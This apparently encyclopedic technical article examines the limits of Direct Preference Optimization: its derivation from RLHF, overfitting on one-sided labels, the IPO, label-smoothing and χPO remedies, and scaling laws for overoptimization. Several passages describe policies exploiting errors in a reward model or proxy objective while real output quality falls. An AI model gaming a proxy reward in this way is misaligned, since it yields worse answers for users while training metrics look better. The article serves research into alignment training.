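# Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization: overfitting, length exploitation and dependence on the reference policy

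## How Direct Preference Optimization works and what it assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a response that a judge preferred, and a response that the judge rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to make a language model follow people's preferences. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open in May 2023. They took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, and after that it spread fast.

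Researchers have since found that a model trained with DPO can overfit its preference pairs, assign less probability to the preferred responses, shift probability to text that nobody rated, and write longer answers that are no better. Its results also vary considerably with the starting model and the choice of pairs. Many of these faults stem from DPO's short mathematical derivation and the assumptions behind it.

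### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. The model is a policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y. The product is tiny for long responses, so the formulas use its logarithm.

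Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied learning from human comparisons to large pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) scaled up the approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their version has three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts here.
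2. Reward modelling. The SFT model generates several responses to each prompt and labelers rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to turn a prompt and a response into a single score that agrees with the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

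The labelers compare responses because scoring them is harder. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not score responses consistently on a fine-grained scale, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons provide almost as much information as scores. Comparisons are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

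Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x,y) and makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. Training the reward model minimizes −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the preferred (winning) response and l the rejected (losing) one. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes neither.

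Reinforcement learning on the score alone would soon lead the model to strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The third step therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the SFT model:

maximize the average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses that the policy generates. The setting β controls the strength of the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues wanted partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is still valid. The usual algorithm for this step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO as clipping each update so that the policy stays near its previous version, and training an extra critic network to estimate how much reward to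 expect. A training run therefore has to coordinate several large networks and generate fresh text throughout, and DPO removes most of this work.

### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective of the third step and solve it on paper. For a given prompt, both the reward and the penalty are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

maximize the average of r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

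Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

minimize the average of log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ] )

The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Its values do not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by the sum, Z(x), makes it one. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between π and the reweighted distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

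π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy weights each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β). With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^5, about 148.

Ziegler and colleagues had already written down this formula before 2023, to estimate the best reward attainable in a toy task. The formula is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Their model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so the sum had more than 10^112 terms.

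The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio, the logarithm of how much more or less probable the response has become. The second is the intractable one, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. So it cancels. Putting a trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and maximizing the likelihood of the labels yields the DPO loss for one pair:

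L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Training minimizes the average of L over all pairs. The implicit reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, and the margin is the difference inside σ, which is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Dropping Z(x) loses no generality in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

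The loss takes about four lines of code. It uses four log-probabilities per pair, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference, and requires no text generation. Because the reference never changes, Lambert advises computing its log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by roughly half.

### What an update does

The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of each training step, is

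∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, both through shared parameters. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. It is near 1 for pairs the model orders badly and near 0 for pairs it already orders well. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one probability and lowered the other without this weight, the model's summaries of Reddit posts collapsed into the word "when" repeated line after line.

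Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then about 7 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47, and the weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38. Log-ratios of −20 and −25 give the same margin, loss and weight, even though both responses are then far less probable than under the reference policy.

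| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −20 | −25 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and reference are the same. In the last row, the preferred response is about 500 million times less likely than at the start, but the rejected response has become less likely by an even larger factor. The loss and weight are the same as in the second row because they depend only on the difference between the log-ratios. A falling DPO loss is therefore not evidence that preferred responses are becoming more likely.

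Small changes per token can also add up to a large shift from the reference. To bring the loss on this pair down to 0.1, the margin has to rise to about 2.25. At β = 0.1, that means a gap of 22.5 between the log-ratios, or a shift in relative odds by a factor of about six billion. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, the gap is only about 0.11 per token. A smaller β requires a wider gap for the same margin, and in this sense it loosens the tie to the reference.

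Comparisons with other responses could in principle rule out the last row. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the two responses lose, other responses gain. If the data also compared those other responses with the first two, their gain would affect the loss. If comparisons linked all possible responses to a prompt, the margins and the sum together would determine the whole policy. Real datasets often have a single pair per prompt, which leaves the overall level of the two probabilities undetermined.

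### What the derivation takes for granted

That is one of five conditions behind the claim that minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy as solving the RLHF objective.

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a single hidden score per response explains every comparison. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this requires the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A to sum to zero for any three responses. For example, if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, people's ordering is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. DPO then learns compromise scores that misstate some of the preferences. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network does not remove this part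 of the error, because it comes from scoring responses one at a time. Finite scores also cannot represent a certain preference, so when every label for a pair favours the same response, training pushes the difference between the two scores towards infinity and the policy overfits.

**DPO assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability.** The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response that starts at zero stays there whatever its reward. Language models give almost any text a tiny positive probability, so the assumption usually holds in theory. In practice, a very small probability is nearly as bad as zero, so the result depends on the reference policy.

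Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out a related case in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, a true reward difference of 0.5 shifts the gap by 5 towards the preferred response. The rejected response is still ahead by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely, even though the loss has fallen as it should. Yang and colleagues take this as proof that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a condition on the reference. That seems too strong, because they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response in this case, and the algebra above holds whether or not the reference meets that condition. The example shows a limit of the KL-penalized objective, which DPO inherits.

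DPO assumes that its preference pairs cover the response space. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage as a cap on how much more probable any policy could make a response than the distribution that produced the data. They prove that DPO cannot guarantee a good policy without this cap, and that the cap is enough if the rewards are accurate on the data. If its reward model gives bounded scores, reinforcement learning needs the cap to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. This is because reinforcement learning applies its KL penalty to text the policy is currently generating, while DPO restrains the policy only on the responses in its dataset.

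Their counterexample has three responses, only two of which appear in the data. A policy whose implicit rewards are slightly too low on both still fits the data within the permitted error. The missing probability has to go to the third response, so when coverage fails, probability can move to out-of-distribution responses. Coverage also depends on the amount of data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proves a match with the true preferences on every possible pair only by assuming infinite data.

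**DPO assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy.** Its derivation optimizes over all probability distributions, but a network with finitely many parameters can express only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The policy starts uniform, and most of the data compare the first response with the third. DPO fits those comparisons by raising the parameter, so the policy comes to favour the second-best response over the best, and the average reward falls below its starting value. This preference reversal can occur even with unlimited pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, depending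 on how often each pair appears in the data.

In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference policy generates both responses in each pair, and people then label them. They recognised that most users would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, they suggested fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using that as the reference. They had to depart from the recipe in their own experiments, where the summarization pairs came from a different, similarly trained SFT model and the dialogue pairs came from an unknown model.

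The algebra does not require this condition. If the pairs cover all prompts and responses and the model can represent the optimum, any source of pairs leads to the same policy. The condition matters because neither assumption holds in practice, so the source of the pairs determines which errors the model makes.

### Two questions left open in 2023

The first experiments with DPO showed few signs of problems. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, and the researchers had barely tuned β. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters.

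The original DPO paper closes with a list of open problems, two of which bear on the later failures. The first is how a DPO policy generalizes out of distribution compared with one trained on an explicit reward model. The paper's only evidence on this was a test in which models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, at the sampling temperature that worked best for both. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one change of subject matter within one task.

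The other question concerned overoptimization, in which continued training improves the trained objective while the real quality of the outputs falls. RLHF was known to suffer from it, since a policy can learn to exploit errors in its reward model. In the dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate had slipped slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether overoptimization was the cause. Lacking a separate reward model does not by itself protect DPO. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that direct objectives "change where the proxy appears". In DPO, the imperfect stand-in for human judgment is the policy's own log-ratio.

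## Overfitting when the preference labels all point one way

Most preference datasets hold one label per pair, so in the data the preferred response always beats the rejected one. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows, and never reaches a minimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that DPO can overfit its data to the point of ignoring the reference policy. The paper proposes another loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which aims at a fixed margin instead.

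### The argument

Write p for the share of people who prefer response y₁ to response y₂.

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the two responses is the log-odds of p, log(p/(1−p)).
2. The best KL-penalized policy multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by e^(gap/β), which equals (p/(1−p))^(1/β).
3. If everyone prefers y₁, then p = 1 and the gap is infinite. The policy gives y₂ zero probability, and no value of β changes this.
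4. The loss depends on the recorded labels and not on the true p. A pair with a single label has a recorded p of 1, so step 3 applies to it whatever people really think.

The formula in step 2 gives these shifts in relative odds:

| Share preferring y₁ | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 4 | 1.15 |
| 99% | about 9 × 10^19 | 99 | 1.58 |
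| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. A share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 4^10 is about a million. A larger β reduces the value in every row except the last.

Step 4 causes most of the harm. Giving a response no probability matters little if it really would lose every comparison. But labelers often disagree, and *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise levels of 20–40% in preference data. When 80% of labelers prefer one response, a single label turns a million-fold shift into an infinite one, and one time in five the infinite shift favours the less popular response. Extra labels help only slowly, because three independent labels on such a pair still all agree 52% of the time.

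### IPO and its fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. Their general objective maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that a response wins and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Taking Ψ to be the log-odds gives RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. With this choice, a rise from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, and Ψ has no upper limit. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1.

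For one pair, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, or in other words the margin divided by β. (The original paper writes τ for β.) A DPO update always pushes h up, though more and more weakly. An IPO update pushes h up while it is below the target and pulls it back down once it is above.

At β = 0.1 the target is 5. If every label favours the same response, h settles at 5, and the relative odds shift by a factor of e^5, about 148. If only 80% of the labels favour it, the target is +5 for those labels and −5 for the rest. The squared loss is smallest when h equals the average of these targets, which is 3, so the odds shift by a factor of about 20.

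| Recorded share | DPO: best h | DPO: shift in odds | IPO: best h | IPO: shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | about 1 million | 3 | 20 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5 | 148 |

IPO does not recover the true 80% from a single label either. It overshoots, but only from 3 to 5.

The table also overstates how conservative IPO has to be, because the same β keeps the policy much closer to the reference under IPO than under DPO. To match DPO's million-fold shift at 80%, IPO needs a β of about 0.022, which gives a one-sided pair a shift of roughly ten-billion-fold. This shift is finite, but it leaves the policy far from the reference. Under IPO, a large enough β is guaranteed to keep the policy close to the reference, a guarantee DPO lacks when the labels are one-sided.

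Papers and software also scale the constant differently, which makes comparisons even harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes the loss with a target of h = 1/β, twice the original. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library also treats β as the reciprocal of the gap, but averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response. With β = 0.1 and two responses of 200 tokens each, a gap of 10 per token is a gap of 2,000 for the whole response. A β reported for IPO therefore means little without the exact formula.

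*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that IPO's squared loss also gives its best policy a closed form, while DPO's best policy generally has only an implicit description. Tang, Guo and colleagues place IPO, DPO and an earlier method called SLiC in one family, and show that the shape of the loss determines how these methods regularize. SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches a set value, so beyond that value it neither increases nor reduces the margin.

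### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandits, toy problems with no prompt and only a few responses. In the first two experiments, the policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, one for each of the responses a, b and c. They trained it for 18,000 steps at several values of β and repeated each run ten times.

In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. DPO ended with all the probability on a at every β. IPO avoided this when β was large.

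The next experiment included a response, c, that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this failure milder but more common, since in a large space of responses many will appear once or twice and never win. The printed dataset compares only a and b, but it must be incomplete, because a response that appears in no pair gets no gradient from either loss. The run presumably included a comparison that c lost.

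Another experiment compared four responses with known win rates. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth and DPO chose the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the outsized weight it gives the 99% win rate. That explanation is doubtful because, if every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth and about 50% for the first. DPO at its optimum would then choose the fourth too, so the reported result more likely comes from the particular sample or training run.

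The first of the three experiments is the most reliable because it confirms the algebraic prediction. None of them used a language model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left that to future work.

### Whether a separate reward model protects RLHF

The argument applies to RLHF as much as to DPO because the two have the same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this even for preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, but their result requires that some finite set of rewards fits the data best, and no such set exists when the labels all point one way.

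They nevertheless expect ordinary RLHF to be more robust in practice, because the reward model underfits. Regularization keeps its scores finite where the data call for infinite ones, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. With a reward gap of 1 instead of infinity and β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the other rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to the reference policy. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

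The explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment with a reward model. The incomplete training it describes can also happen in DPO, and they acknowledge that early stopping curbs the overfitting. But RLHF gives more control, because a team can stop training the reward model early and still optimize the policy fully against it. In DPO, the choice of when to stop determines both how closely the model fits the labels and how far it moves from the reference policy.

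*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings back the reward model without reinforcement learning and trains the policy to reproduce its scores, which gives each pair its own finite target. The paper also proposes a cautious version that maximizes the worst-case improvement over a family of plausible reward models, because a reliable reward model has to come from the same noisy preferences.

### Why real models stay short of the optimum

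The argument describes where DPO training would end if it ran forever on a model able to fit every pair. Real runs are short: a language model is usually trained on each pair one to three times, whereas each of the three comparisons in the first bandit experiment came up about 54,000 times.

DPO's gradient weight also shrinks as the margin grows, so under plain gradient descent a large margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a margin of 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did. Optimizers such as Adam, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used, rescale small gradients and increase the margin faster. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC after a finite number of steps because, they argue, practical training does not run to convergence.

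However, stopping early does not by itself keep the policy near the reference, because at β = 0.1 even a modest reward margin corresponds to a very large shift in the odds between the preferred and rejected responses.

Shared parameters also limit overfitting, because a network cannot set the probabilities of one pair without affecting similar ones. If 80% of the labels on similar pairs favour the more detailed answer, for example, a model that learns this general pattern will settle on a finite margin, much as if it had many labels for one pair. Shared parameters no longer limit overfitting when the model has enough capacity to memorize pairs one by one.

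*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reported signs of such memorization. The team trained Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 64,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses. GPT-4 had scored four responses to every prompt. The top-scoring one became the preferred response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response. With β at 0.1, the model ordered every training pair correctly after one epoch, or one pass through the data.

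They called this strong overfitting and were surprised that it did not hurt performance on chat benchmarks. After one epoch of DPO, the model scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, and won 86% of the time on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The final version, trained with DPO for three epochs, reached 7.34 and 91%. However, longer DPO training lowered the scores when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch.

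This is good evidence against the idea that DPO fails as soon as it has fitted its data, but weaker evidence against the argument made by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because perfect accuracy requires only that every margin be above zero. A model with a margin of 0.1 on every pair would have perfect accuracy while staying close to the reference policy. The benchmarks are also a lenient test, because GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the benchmark answers. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is known to favour verbose answers and models distilled from it.

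### Label smoothing

A simple way to limit the margin is to treat every label as possibly wrong. Conservative DPO assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and changes the loss for a pair with margin m to

L = −(1−ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The second term grows with the margin, so the loss has a minimum at the finite margin log((1−ε)/ε). The best margin is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. A margin of 1.39 is also the correct reward gap for a pair in which one response is truly preferred 80% of the time, so smoothing at 0.2 gives the right answer for such a pair if its single label names the more popular response.

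Label smoothing sets the same target margin for a pair with 99% annotator agreement as for one with 55%. It can also correct for disagreement that the data already reflects. If a model generalizes across many similar pairs and 20% of their labels favor the minority choice, those labels already limit the margin, and smoothing at 0.2 lowers the effective majority share from 80% to 68%. Even with a capped margin, the policy can move far from the reference. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one still shift by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion, relative to the reference policy.

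Users have to turn smoothing on themselves. Hugging Face accepts any ε between 0 and 0.5, and PyTorch's *DPOLoss* defaults to β = 0.1 and no smoothing. For labels that are wrong, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) offers a corrected loss, which held up better than smoothing in the paper's tests.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness to the KL penalty. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the reference policy, so it is only a little larger for a response made a thousand times likelier than for one made a hundred times likelier. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best KL-penalized policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about e^(R/β). They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows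 with the ratio itself and lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing a response's log-ratio, log u, with u + log u. Suppose the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3 and training has to reach a margin of 2.25 at β = 0.1. DPO must then make the preferred response about 300 million times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while χPO needs to make it only 17 times as likely.

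The extra term matters only for increases. When u is far below 1, u + log u is almost the same as log u, so training can still enlarge the margin without limit by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero. A second change prevents this on one-sided labels by clipping the difference between the two implicit rewards at 2R. Once a pair's difference passes that limit, the pair no longer affects training. The theory also assumes bounded rewards, which excludes preferences with probability 1, and its error bound contains the factor e^(2R). At R = 4.6, the smallest value that allows a 99% preference, this factor is nearly 10,000.

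Huang and colleagues mainly studied a related problem, in which the policy shifts toward a response whose reward can't be determined from the data. In their example, the reference policy gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5 half the time. It gives two rare responses 5% of the time each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the remaining 40% goes to another response with a reward of 0. In a dataset of ten pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears, and a learner may then mistake the worthless one for the good one. With that mistake and β = 0.1, DPO's formula puts 94% of the probability on the worthless rare response, and the average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Under the same conditions, the chi-squared formula puts 26% on that response and 72% on the safe one, for an average reward of 0.36.

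They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

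DPO and χPO perform equally well, within the error, at β = 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues consider the standard setting for DPO. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, and its advantage is very large at β = 0.005. So χPO makes the choice of settings much less risky, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to improve a well-tuned run. The experiment also covers only one small model on one task, and χPO's own performance had declined after four epochs at β = 0.05.

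Later work has done more to extend χPO than to test it on large models. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to corrupted labels and to privacy constraints on the data. χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the preference pairs, because otherwise distance from the reference doesn't show where the data are sparse. Public datasets often violate this assumption, so *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a method for data from an unknown source. It fits several reward estimates to the same preferences, whereas χPO relies on one. In the paper's test problem, the best of three responses makes up 93% of the data, so any estimate of the other two is unreliable.

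## Output quality that peaks early and then declines

Large margins are a problem only if they make the model's answers worse. To test this, researchers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and have a judge rate each copy's answers. In most of these tests, the answers improve at first and then get worse, sometimes before the first pass through the training pairs is complete.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

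In RLHF, researchers can detect overoptimization by comparing the reward model's score with the real quality of the answers. DPO has no separate reward score, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measure the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy instead. This divergence grows with longer training or a smaller β. A run overoptimizes when the divergence increases and the policy's answers get worse.

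In ordinary overfitting, the loss falls on the training pairs and rises on pairs held out of training. Both losses are computed on fixed responses, whereas overoptimization concerns the text that the policy generates. A policy can rank held-out pairs as well as before and still write worse answers, because each pair tests only two of the many possible responses. Zephyr, by contrast, kept improving after it had fitted its training pairs.

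*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's decline as overfitting to the training set, in contrast to reinforcement learning, where the policy explores and finds responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. Overfitting alone does not fully explain the 2024 experiments, in which the loss on held-out prompts poorly predicted the decline.

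### The result for explicit reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured the effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

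The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. Policy size made little difference, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

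At a given distance from the initial policy, runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### The experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC

Rafailov and colleagues used open language models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO or SLiC at one of seven values of β. This gave 63 combinations of method, β and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

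For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most of the loosely constrained runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse. A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size of 128. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates, so the decline began soon after it reached its full value. The team evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may be somewhat earlier or later.

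The smallest model fared worst, moving much further from the reference than the larger models at the same β and showing signs of overoptimization almost immediately. This differs from the RLHF result, where policy size hardly mattered but reward model size did. A likely reason is that DPO uses one network as both policy and reward model, so a small policy also has a poor implicit reward.

Output quality declined least with IPO, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. IPO's advantage comes partly from keeping the policy closer to the reference policy at the same β.

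With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline. But the same early peak and decline recurs across losses and model sizes, which is stronger evidence than any single curve. It also appeared when Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on dialogue data with DPO and SLiC. Adding a length penalty did not remove the pattern.

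### Reading the fitted law

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted their reinforcement learning results well, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to DPO, IPO and SLiC:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

R is the gold score in the first paper and the win rate in the second. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to measured results. Both papers call them α and β, but this β is not the β parameter in DPO. The term a·d is the gain from moving away from the reference policy, and b·d·log d is the loss, which eventually grows faster.

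At the peak the slope is zero. The slope of R is a − b log d − b, so the peak lies at

d* = e^(a/b − 1), with height R(d*) = b·d*

Only the ratio of a to b determines where the peak lies. If a is 2.5 times b, then d* = e^1.5, about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. Writing d as a multiple k of d* turns the law into R = b·d*·k(1 − log k), so every curve has the same shape once its peak is known:

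| KL divergence, relative to the peak | R, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

A run that stops at a quarter of the best KL divergence ends 15% below the peak value, while one that continues to four times the best divergence ends 39% below it. If the law holds, stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor.

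The law is less reliable at the start of training. It sets R to zero when the policy equals the reference, but the reference is a fine-tuned model that already wins some comparisons with human summaries. The law's slope is also infinite at that point, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds nearby.

The DPO data do not show that this formula is the best fit either. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The two can differ considerably beyond the measured range. The simplest quadratic, d(a − bd), returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence, while the formula does so at 7.4 times. The formula therefore summarizes completed runs well, but a team cannot use it to find the peak for a new model without first measuring some win rates.

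### Why the restraint weakens during training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the decline to the way DPO approximates its KL penalty. Near the start of training, when the gap h between the two log-ratios is close to zero, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term increases the gap, and the squared term limits that increase. If the current policy generated the pairs, the squared term's average gradient would point in the same direction as the KL penalty's gradient. But DPO's pairs are fixed, so the squared term becomes a worse substitute for the penalty as the policy moves away from the responses in them. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients agreed closely at large β, but at small β they diverged and could even point in opposing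 directions.

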